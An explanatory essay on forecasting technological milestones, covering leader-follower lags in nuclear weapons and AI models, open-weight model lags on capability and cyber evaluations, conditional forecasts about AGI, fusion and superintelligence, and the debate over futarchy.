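Some waits are longer because the problem is harder. Fermi's reactor started up four years after chemists in Berlin discovered fission. Physicists began serious work on controlled fusion around 1950, but it took until December 2022 for an experiment in California to release more energy from fusion than its lasers had delivered to the fuel. In the meantime, thousands of people worked on fusion and governments spent tens of billions of dollars on it. Even without an exact measure of effort, it is clear that fusion took far more work.

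The time taken to reach a milestone is better evidence of difficulty when the effort, method and starting date were the same, as they nearly were when AlphaZero learned three games from scratch. The same program overtook the leading program in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, after about 2 hours, compared with 4 for chess and 30 for Go. This is fair evidence that Go was the hardest of the three for that method. The shorter time for shogi is poor evidence that it is easier than chess, because each milestone was to beat an existing program, and programmers had spent much longer perfecting the ones for chess.

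Even in a fair comparison, one pair of dates leaves a lot of room for luck. Suppose that two problems received equal effort, that each had a constant hazard rate, and that the forecaster starts from Sevilla and Erdil's prior, which favours no particular unit of time. If A took s years and B took t years, then

P(B was harder) = t/(s + t)

where "harder" means that B had the lower hazard rate. If B took twice as long as A, the probability is 67 percent. At three times as long it is 75 percent, and at ten times as long it is 91 percent. A problem that took 30 years, when a similar one took ten, still has a one in four chance of having been the easier of the two.

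Comparing groups of problems is much more reliable. If ten problems of one kind took three times as long on average as ten of another, the same calculation gives a 99 percent chance that the slower kind was harder. For example, a researcher could study whether conjectures in geometry are harder than those in number theory by taking every conjecture posed in each field during the 1950s, solved or not, and estimating how many people worked on them each year.

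## What does the lag between a leader and a follower measure?

A lag is easier to interpret than a gap because both parties reach the same milestone, so the time between them can't be due to one milestone being harder than the other. But a lag still depends on both how far behind the follower is and how fast the leader has been moving.

Imagine a graph with a curve for each party's score on some index over time. The vertical distance between the curves is the number of points by which the follower trails today. The horizontal distance is the time since the leader had the score that the follower has now, and this is the lag. If the leader has improved at a steady rate,

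lag = vertical distance ÷ leader's rate of progress

If a leader gains 15 points a year on an index, a follower 5 points behind has a lag of four months. If the leader gains 30 points a year, the same 5-point gap is a lag of two months. The lag can therefore halve without the follower closing any of the gap in points. If the follower stays four months behind while the pace doubles, the gap grows from 5 points to 10.

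If instead only the leader speeds up, from 15 to 30 points a year, while the follower continues at 15, then after a year the follower is 20 points behind, four times as far as before. The leader passed the follower's present score eight months ago, so the lag has only doubled. But the follower will need 16 months to reach the leader's present score. Both figures are fair answers to "How far behind is it?", because the first depends on the leader's past progress and the second on the follower's future progress. Published lags are nearly always the first kind, since the second is a forecast.

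The lag has one advantage over the vertical distance, which depends on the scale the index's designers chose. If they squared every score, the distances in points would change, but the leader would still have reached the follower's score on the same date.

### Which event counts

The Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb in August 1949, a little over four years after the United States. The lag for the hydrogen bomb depends on which tests we compare.

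| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Any fusion in a nuclear explosion | May 1951 | August 1953 | 2 years 3 months |
| First test widely described as a hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | August 1953 | 9 months |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb dropped from an aircraft | May 1956 | November 1955 | Soviet lead of 6 months |

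The nine-month lag is between two different inventions. The American bomb of 1952 released about 10 megatons. It kept its fusion fuel apart from the fission bomb that set it off, a two-stage design that engineers can scale up almost without limit. The Soviet device of August 1953 released about 0.4 megatons. It had layers of fusion fuel around a single fission core, and its designers could not have made it many times more powerful. They tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955, so the lag for that invention was three years.

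The Soviet device of 1953 was better in one respect, because a bomber could have carried it. The American one weighed about 80 tons and needed refrigerated liquid fuel. The last row of the table is less impressive than it looks, because the United States already had two-stage bombs that its aircraft could carry in 1954 but waited until 1956 to test one by dropping it.

### What copying does to a lag

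The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one the United States dropped on Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of it in 1945. Soviet designers had a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own in mind, but they built the copy first because they knew the American design worked. They tested their own design in 1951.

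Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. If so, the four-year lag would have been five or six years without the stolen design. Once Soviet scientists had the design, the rest of the lag mostly reflected work they couldn't copy, such as finding and mining the uranium their reactors needed to make plutonium.

Even a follower without spies can save time by watching the leader. During the Second World War, the United States simultaneously funded several methods of enriching uranium because nobody knew which would succeed. By the end of 1945, everyone knew that a bomb was possible, and a public American report had described the main methods.

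A short lag doesn't show that the follower could have done the work alone. This matters most if the leader stops or starts keeping its results secret. A follower with its own research programme can then carry on and take the lead, while one that relies on the leader's results soon has nothing left to copy.

### Putting AI models on one scale

To measure a lag in AI, researchers need a scale that covers both old and new models. A single benchmark seldom does, because weak models score near zero on a hard one and strong models score near 100 percent on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Their formula is

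score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps every score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 50 percent on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0. Model B scores 88 percent on it, which puts B at 2. B then scores 50 percent on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must also be 2. Model C has no score on the easy benchmark but scores 73 percent on the hard one, which puts it at 3. A and C have no benchmark in common, but B's scores on both benchmarks place them on the same scale, with C 3 units ahead of A.

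Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with results on fewer than four benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the same method with different units. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126 on that index and GPT-5 scores 150. This 24-point lead doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 19 percent better, because the index's zero is arbitrary.

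Their results also show how much a lag depends on the leader's speed. The ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of one another. In the best fit, the frontier, meaning the strongest models at each date, rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. A gap of 0.2 units is a lag of nearly seven months at the earlier rate and three and a half months at the later one. The date and size of the speed-up are uncertain, since the same procedure found a speed-up in 38 percent of simulations that had none.

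A single number doesn't show which tasks a model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. So either company could be behind the other, depending on the task. The index also leaves out price and speed, weights mathematics and reasoning heavily, and probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, which few models have done well on yet.

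### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier since January 2023 by an average of three months, or about 7 points on Epoch AI's index. For January to May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months and a difference of 8 points. The 90 percent interval for the difference runs from 7 to 11 points, so these figures are weak evidence that open models have fallen further behind.

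Dividing the 8-point gap by OpenAI's rate of progress gives a longer lag of about seven months. OpenAI's best score rose by about 1.1 points a month between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Most of the difference from Epoch's four-month lag comes from how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up. It recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts the open model as level with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. Requiring the open model's main score to be higher would raise Epoch's lag to six months.

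The gap in scores between a leader and a follower can jump while the lag in time barely changes. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, it scored 151.6, about 6 points below OpenAI's best model at the time, which scored 157.7. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi's level five months earlier, so Kimi's lag was five months. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to almost 8 points, but the lag had grown by only three days. Both the gap and the lag are imprecise, because the uncertainty interval for Kimi's score runs from 148 to 159.

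A lag is shortest on the day the follower releases something, then grows by a day each day until its next release. If open models were always four months behind on release and a new one came out every three months, the average lag would be five and a half months. Epoch averages over every day in the period. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) instead compares release dates, using an index from the company Artificial Analysis. By that measure, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached the level of GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, though the leading closed model was by then 9 points ahead.

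Epoch AI thinks its figure may be too low, for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models. If a company has used a model internally for three months before releasing it, a follower that matches it four months after the release is seven months behind.

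The open-weight lag can easily differ from China's lag behind the United States. People often treat them as the same because the strongest open models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese and the strongest closed ones American. If an American company published the parameters of its best model tomorrow, the open-weight lag would fall to zero without changing China's. If a Chinese company kept its best model private, the open-weight lag would make China look further behind than it was.

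### The lag on cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures the lag in hacking ability separately. In the summer of 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

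AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

In the second test, a model had to break into a simulated company network and work its way through it in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking when it came out. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than the headline range. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer tests of this kind, and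 because a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than poor hacking.

The fall in the lag from 6–10 months to 4–7 doesn't prove that open models are catching up. The midpoint of the range fell from 8 months to 5.5. If closed models improved about 45 percent faster in the later period, that would explain the whole change, even if the vertical distance between open and closed models stayed the same. AISI does report rapid progress at the frontier up to February 2026, but not a rate that would show whether this happened.

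AISI measured a short lag for GLM-5.2, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the same model "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". Both can be right, because closed models had made a large jump in April, and a model can be far less capable than the leaders while trailing them by only a short time.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, may also affect the lag. The two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. If so, a lag measured on easier tests would make Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it is on the hardest work.

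### When a past lag predicts a future one

Forecasters used lags long before AI benchmarks existed. If one technology regularly follows another, the leader's past can be used to forecast the follower's future, and the leader is called a precursor. In *A development of explicit methods in technological forecasting*, Lenz (1959) used the speeds of combat aircraft to predict those of transport aircraft. The forecaster plots the top speed of each kind of aircraft by year, measures the horizontal distance between the curves, and moves the combat curve to the right by that amount. A 12-year lag gives a 12-year forecast without any guess about future combat aircraft.

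A rough comparison using a few well-known aircraft, instead of Lenz's data, shows how the method can go wrong. The Messerschmitt 262 fighter flew at about 540 miles an hour in 1944, and the Soviet Tu-104 airliner could match that when it entered service in 1956. The F-104 fighter, which could fly at twice the speed of sound, entered service in 1958. Adding the same 12-year lag predicts an equally fast airliner in 1970, but Concorde didn't begin carrying passengers until 1976.

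After that, airliners stopped following. Concorde retired in 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it. Air forces were willing to spend heavily on speed, but airlines also had to consider fuel and noise. The lag had not been stable before the war either. In 1933 the Boeing 247 airliner was faster than the US Army's main fighter, so a forecaster then might have concluded that there was no lag.

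Nuclear weapons allow a slightly better test, because four countries followed the United States to both the fission bomb and the two-stage hydrogen bomb.

| Country | Lag for fission bomb (years) | Lag for two-stage hydrogen bomb (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Britain | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| France | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| China | 19.3 | 14.6 |

A forecaster who expected each country's second lag to equal its first would have been wrong by between one and five years, which is respectable for lags that range from 3 to 16 years. The forecast would have put France ahead of China, but China tested its hydrogen bomb 14 months before France did. The first lag was a good guide to whether a country would take a few years or more than a decade, but not to the order of two countries whose lags were fairly close.

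Lags between AI models have varied at least as much. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and DeepSeek released a capable open model of the same kind only four months later. A forecaster relying on the first lag would have expected DeepSeek's model at least eight months later than it arrived.

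A past lag is most useful when the follower still has the same goal and can still achieve it the same way, and least useful just after the leader has made a jump, because nobody knows yet whether followers can repeat it. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. If the lag were four to seven months, an open model would match them between August and November. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will do so.

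In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier on the hacking version of its index. That places GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of about March or April, too close to the jump to show whether an open model has matched it. For people who defend computer systems, a model's absolute level may matter more than its lag. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

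## What does a conditional forecast add?

Using a lag to predict when a follower will catch up is a simple conditional forecast. The same kind of forecast can link two different milestones, A and B. It shows how the forecast for B would change if the date of A were known, which two separate forecasts don't show.

People usually make such forecasts in one of two forms. They give the chance that B arrives by some date if A does, or they estimate how long B will take once A has arrived. An order forecast needs slightly more detail than the first form provides:

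P(A first) = sum over all dates t of P(A arrives at t) × P(B arrives after t | A arrives at t)

The vertical bar means "given that". The formula is the same as the earlier one for an order, except that B's survival function now depends on when A arrives, so the two dates no longer have to be independent.

Take fusion and seasonal storage again, with the same separate forecasts as before. Suppose the forecaster now thinks that early fusion would be a sign of early storage:

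| Fusion arrives | Probability | Storage in the 2030s | Storage in the 2040s | Storage later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030s | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 2040s | 40% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Later or never | 30% | 10% | 20% | 70% |

Multiplying each row by the probability of its fusion date gives the probability of every pair of dates, called the joint distribution. The probability that fusion arrives in an earlier decade than storage is 30% × 70% + 40% × 50%, or 41 percent, compared with 44 percent when the dates were independent. The probability that storage arrives in an earlier decade falls from 23 to 17 percent, and the probability that neither arrives before 2050 rises from 15 to 21 percent. The weighted averages of the last three columns are still 20, 30 and 50 percent, as they must be for the forecaster's answers to be consistent.

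The table also implies a 59 percent chance of storage before 2050 if fusion arrives before 2050, but that figure alone is not enough to forecast which comes first. Both arrive before 2050 in 41 percent of cases, made up of 12 percent where fusion arrives in an earlier decade, 8 percent where storage does, and 21 percent where they arrive in the same decade.

A forecast of the gap can give the order directly if it allows negative answers, which the question "How long after A will B arrive?" does not. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, asks how many years before or after the arrival of AGI the world's GDP will first be 25 percent higher than in every previous year. This question is listed as related to will_aldred and Matthew_Barnett's *Transformative AI Date* (2023). The median answer was about four years after AGI, but the lower quartile was more than a year before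 it, so the forecasters gave at least a one in four chance to the economic milestone coming first.

### How two milestones can be linked

A and B are most tightly linked when A is a prerequisite for B. For example, a country cannot build a two-stage hydrogen bomb before it has a fission bomb. In such cases, the chance of having B by a given date is the chance of having A by then multiplied by the chance of having B by then if A has been reached. If those chances are 60 and 50 percent, B has a 30 percent chance.

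A can also speed up B without being necessary for it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling" for cases in which developing one technology predictably tends to lead to another, either as a necessary precursor or as an obvious next step. One of his examples is whole brain emulation, scanning a brain in detail and running a copy on a computer. Research towards that goal might teach engineers enough about the brain to build a different kind of AI before any emulation worked. People who funded emulation so that it would come first could then cause the other kind of AI to come first instead.

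Forecasters on Metaculus seem to expect a strong effect in the other direction, from AGI to emulation. In October 2026 they gave "mind uploading" a 0.5 percent chance of happening before AGI and a 4.5 percent chance of happening by five years after it. Most of the difference probably comes from the help they expect from AGI, since their median date for AGI was only four years away. But fewer than 100 people answered each question, and small probabilities are hard to judge.

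An early A suggests an early B if the two have a common cause, such as a funding boom. When they compete for resources, an early A is usually a sign that B will come later. Suppose a company has one good team, and outsiders think it is equally likely to be working on A or B. The project with the team has an 80 percent chance of success by 2035 and the other has a 20 percent chance, so outsiders should give B a 50 percent chance. If A succeeds by then, the team was probably working on A, and the chance that B also succeeds by 2035 falls to 32 percent. But the team may move to B once A is finished, which would shorten the remaining wait.

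| Link | What an early A suggests about B | What happens to B if someone brings A forward |
|---|---|---|
| A is a prerequisite of B | Earlier | Earlier, if the lack of A was holding it up |
| A speeds up B | Earlier | Earlier |
| Common cause | Earlier | No change |
| Competition for resources | Usually later | Later, unless finishing A frees resources in time |

### Converting a conditional median

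People who repeat a published forecast sometimes leave out its condition. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 and, if they do, a median date of 2050.

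It would be wrong to report this as an even chance of AGI by 2050. Half of 80 percent is 40 percent, and the experts' other dates convert in the same way:

| Date | Chance of agreement by then, if it happens before 2100 | Outright chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

An unconditional chance of 50 percent corresponds to 62.5 percent in the middle column, which falls halfway between 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to different questions may come from different people.

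The difference can change which milestone has the earlier median. If seasonal storage had an unconditional median of 2054, it would appear to come after AGI using the published AGI median of 2050, but before AGI using 2057.

### Fusion five years after AGI

Metaculus' *By five years after AGI, will nuclear fusion provide >10%* (2024) links two milestones in one question. In early 2025, 35 forecasters gave a 12 percent chance, with a range of 5 to 25 percent, that fusion would supply more than a tenth of the world's energy by five years after AGI. The question is part of Metaculus' series *Five Years After AGI* (2024), which also assumes that AGI does not cause human extinction.

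The 12 percent covers every case in which fusion reaches the 10 percent level no later than five years after AGI, including cases where it does so before AGI. So if AGI arrives and people survive it, the chance that fusion came first is at most 12 percent. The mind-uploading forecasts are more useful for working out which milestone comes first, because a separate question about what happens before AGI lets us split the total into 0.5 percentage points before AGI and 4 after.

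The fusion forecast also leaves out the futures in which AGI never arrives. Suppose AGI has an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100, and fusion would reach the 10 percent level by then in 30 percent of the futures without AGI. If we ignore the small chance of extinction, the overall chance that fusion comes first before 2100 is at most 80% × 12% + 20% × 30%, or about 16 percent. More than a third of that comes from futures the original question excludes.

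To learn how much the forecasters thought AGI would help fusion, we would need their forecast for fusion by the same date without AGI. Still, 12 percent looks very high unless they expected AGI to help a lot. Fission has supplied power grids since the 1950s but has never provided a tenth of the world's energy.

### Two answers about one gap

Metaculus also asks for a gap directly. casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asks how long the first superintelligent AI will take to follow. Other questions on the site ask for the dates of the first "weakly general" AI and the first "general" AI. The answers don't seem to fit together:

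| Median forecast | Late October 2025 | Late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | September 2027 | September 2027 |
| General AI | June 2033 | November 2030 |
| Difference between those two dates | 68 months | 38 months |
| Weak AGI to superintelligence, asked directly | 33 months | 28 months |

In 2025, the direct estimate of the time from general AI to superintelligence was less than half the difference between the dates forecast for each, even though superintelligence sounds harder and so should take longer.

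The definitions explain some of this. An early wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets a modest standard for the weaker milestone. A single system has to pass a fairly easy conversation test, score 90 percent on a test of common-sense reading, match a good student at school mathematics and learn an old video game called *Montezuma's Revenge*. *When will the first general AI system be devised* sets a much stricter standard, which includes broad expert knowledge, a robot that can assemble a model car and a two-hour conversation in which the judges actively try to expose the machine. An AI could surpass every scientist before a robot built the car. Superintelligence could therefore arrive before "general AI" if it means only intellectual work, but that explanation fails if it has to cover every human task, including physical ones.

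Even with strictly nested definitions, the two answers could both be right, because subtracting medians need not give the median gap. Consider three possible futures:

| Probability | Weak AGI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2027 | 2029 | 2 years |
| 30% | 2027 | 2045 | 18 years |
| 40% | 2031 | 2033 | 2 years |

The median dates are 2027 and 2033, six years apart, but the gap is only two years in 70 percent of cases. If superintelligence followed general AI within a few months, the median gap between weak AGI and superintelligence would also be well under six years.

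Nobody has shown that Metaculus forecasters had such a pattern in mind, and the result may instead reflect who answered each question. About 330 people had answered the gap question, against roughly 1,800 for the date of general AI, and those who did may expect faster progress than the rest. They may also revise their answers less often. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the median for general AI moved about two and a half years closer, while the direct gap fell by less than five months.

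Forecasts on a related question support this suspicion. In October 2025, forecasters gave a median of 22 months from weak AGI to the first superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers questions. Any superintelligent AI could presumably answer questions too, so every percentile for the oracle should be no later than the same percentile for superintelligent AI. But the upper quartile for the oracle was 159 months, while the upper quartile for superintelligent AI on Metaculus two days later was 135 months. If every superintelligent AI does count as an oracle, these two forecasts are inconsistent.

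The median also doesn't show how unsure forecasters were. In July 2025, the Metaculus forecast for the gap to superintelligence had quartiles of 8 months and 10 years, with a 12 percent chance of more than 50 years. A gap of 68 months is well within those quartiles.

### When the date moves and the conditional forecast stays

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for HLMI moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The surveys also asked how likely explosive technological progress would be within two years of HLMI, assuming HLMI exists. The median answer was 20 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

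If respondents meant both answers, they expected HLMI sooner but had not changed their view of what would follow. Early explosive progress then became more likely only because they expected HLMI sooner. The constant 20 percent may also be a round number that people choose when they have little to go on, and answers to such surveys depend on how the questions are worded.

Conditional forecasts can also show why people disagree. Suppose two economists both expect 2 percent annual growth without rapid AI progress. One gives rapid progress a 50 percent chance and expects it to bring 4 percent growth. The other gives it a 10 percent chance but expects 12 percent growth if it happens. Both forecast average growth of 3 percent, but news of a breakthrough would raise the second economist's forecast much more.

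In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about its economic effects. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public how likely each scenario was and what would happen to the economy in it. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work, costs no more and is at least as reliable. The scenarios describe what AI could do, so respondents had to judge how quickly businesses would adopt it.

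The median respondent in every group expected annual GDP growth of 2.5 percent overall. Assuming rapid progress, experts forecast about 4 percent, and economists, taken separately, forecast 3.5 percent. The economists also disagreed much more about growth in this scenario than about growth overall. Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how soon it would arrive. More evidence about when it will arrive would therefore leave most of that disagreement unresolved.

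### Asking for conditional forecasts and scoring them

Organisers usually ask two questions: "Will B happen by 2040 if A happens by 2035?" and "Will B happen by 2040 if A does not happen by 2035?" By the end of 2035 one of the conditions has failed, so the organisers void that question and score only the other. This still rewards honesty. A forecaster's expected score on the first question is the chance that A happens by 2035 multiplied by the expected score if it does, and the forecaster's answer has no effect on the score if it doesn't.

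Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, use the same rule. A trader might pay 30 cents for a contract that pays $1 if A and B both happen and refunds the 30 cents if A doesn't happen. In *Conditional Markets*, Hanson shows how to get the same information from ordinary contracts. His example is whether moving troops makes war more likely. Suppose a contract on "troops move and war follows" costs 6 cents, and one on "troops move" costs 20 cents. Dividing the first price by the second gives a 30 percent chance of war if troops move. If "no move, but war" costs 8 cents and "no move" costs 80 cents, the chance of war without a move is 10 percent.

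The main drawback of voiding is that forecasts conditional on unlikely events rarely get a score. Of 100 forecasts that each depend on an event with a 5 percent chance, about 95 will be void. Forecasts of a gap also take a long time to score, since a question about the five years after AGI cannot resolve until AGI has arrived and, in most cases, another five years have passed.

### Which milestones are worth watching

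A forecaster could use countless earlier events as conditions for a distant outcome. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find the most useful ones. A conditional tree starts from an "ultimate question", in this case whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and adds earlier events that would make the outcome more or less likely. They interviewed 21 experts and three skilled forecasters, turned the suggested events into 75 questions with clear resolution criteria, and asked eight skilled forecasters how each possible answer would change their view of the extinction risk.

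They ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much uncertainty an answer is expected to remove. If p is the present probability of the ultimate outcome, q the chance that the earlier event happens, and p₁ and p₀ the probabilities of the outcome with and without it, then

value of information = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). The function H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when x is 0 or 1 and greatest at one half. Dividing the result by H(p) gives the share of the uncertainty that the question should remove.

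Suppose a forecaster gives fusion a 20 percent chance of supplying a tenth of the world's energy by 2070, and considers two earlier events:

| Earlier event | Chance that it happens | Fusion forecast if it does | Fusion forecast if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first plant sells power by 2040 | 50% | 35% | 5% | 15% |
| An unexpected discovery makes plants very cheap by 2040 | 2% | 90% | 18.6% | 5% |

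The discovery would change the forecast far more, but it probably won't happen, so the ordinary event is about three times as informative. McCaslin and colleagues asked their interviewees for events with at least a 10 percent chance of happening, but noticed that the interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely ones.

The questions from the interviews that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. The best question in the study, about AI causing large-scale deaths without an effective response, would remove 6 percent of the uncertainty, compared with 0.3 percent for the best popular question. The study had only eight forecasters, so its ranking of individual questions is not reliable. The scores also depend on forecasters' guesses about how they would change their minds, which nobody can check until the questions start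 to resolve. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), Metaculus later invited the public to forecast extinction conditional on four of the most informative events.

In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) measured actual changes of mind instead. They gave eight AI models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and asked them to name an earlier event that would be informative about each one. They then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before the event was settled with its average price in the 24 hours after. Nobody can observe how the price would have moved if the event had gone the other way, so the value of a single question remains unknown. Averaging over many questions solves this problem because each outcome appears in the data about as often as it was likely to happen.

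More capable models suggested more informative events, with a correlation of 0.90. But even the best three, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline of price changes at random times, and the other five did not clearly beat it. It seems hard to find an event that will change people's minds about a later one, even when both are only months away.

### Why a conditional probability is not an effect

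McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal, and for forecasting there was no need to. But people who want to *change* when B arrives need to know whether A would cause it to come sooner. Suppose a funding boom and a slump are equally likely, and A has no effect on B at all. In 100 imagined futures, the results might be:

| Funding | Futures | A reached | B reached, among futures with A | B reached, among futures without A |
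|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 50 | 40 | 24 of 40 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Slump | 50 | 10 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All | 100 | 50 | 26 of 50 (52%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |

Within a boom or a slump, A makes no difference to B's chance. In the bottom row, B has a 52 percent chance with A and 28 percent without it only because A is a sign that money was plentiful. If a government brought about A without changing the rest of the funding, B's chance would stay at its average of 40 percent. Statisticians write the 52 percent figure as P(B | A) and the 40 percent figure as P(B | do(A)).

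Someone forecasting which milestone comes first needs P(B | A), which takes into account everything that A's arrival would reveal, whereas someone deciding whether to subsidise A needs P(B | do(A)), the probability of B if A is made to happen. The Chicago Fed paper makes this distinction. In its rapid scenario, experts expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, but attributed only about half of that fall to AI.

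### The dispute over conditional markets

Hanson has long proposed that organisations make decisions by comparing conditional markets, a system he calls futarchy. A company's board could ask traders to forecast the share price if it dismisses the chief executive and if it doesn't, then choose the option with the higher price. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, argues that this cannot work in general, because the markets estimate P(B | A), how likely B is when A happens, and the board needs P(B | do(A)), how likely B would be if the board made A happen. It gives the example of vitamin D. People with high levels are only about 56 percent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and trials suggest the vitamin itself does little. Similarly, a dismissal might reveal that the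 board was already in turmoil, which would lower the share price even if the new chief executive was better.

Letting the market make the decision does not remove the problem. Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A has a 60 percent chance of landing heads. There is a 59 percent chance that coin B always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, the organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price, and holders of the other coin's contracts get their money back. A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B because its contracts carry less risk. If somebody finds out that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and the holders will get a refund, and if it always lands heads, they will win.

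Dynomight also offers a proof that no other payout rule would fix this, as long as the organisers cancel all bets on an option whose price ends too low. If two traders' beliefs about an option differ only on what would happen in the cancelled cases, both will offer the same price, because those cases never affect the payout.

When Bolton Bailey ran the coin market with real traders, they did price B far above A. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts this result and says he has discussed the problem since 1999. In his view, it arises only when traders set a price, new information then appears, and the decision depends on that information. In Bailey's market, the organisers revealed the truth about B a day before closing, and the prices were accurate from then on. Hanson proposes announcing each decision just before making it and letting people with inside knowledge trade.

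Dynomight had a second version in which traders don't know when the decision will come. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the organisers settle the market at once and an equal chance that they reveal the truth about B. There is then an even chance that the decision comes before the truth. If p is a fair price for B, it must satisfy

p = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41 × p)

The last term is the refund when B turns out to be the tails coin. Solving the equation gives a price of about 74 cents, well above the true 59. Choosing B does little harm here, because A is only slightly better. But if A had a 70 percent chance of heads, traders would still price B higher, and someone deciding early would choose a coin 11 percentage points less likely to land heads. Hanson agrees that the price is biased here, and suggests holding a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option.

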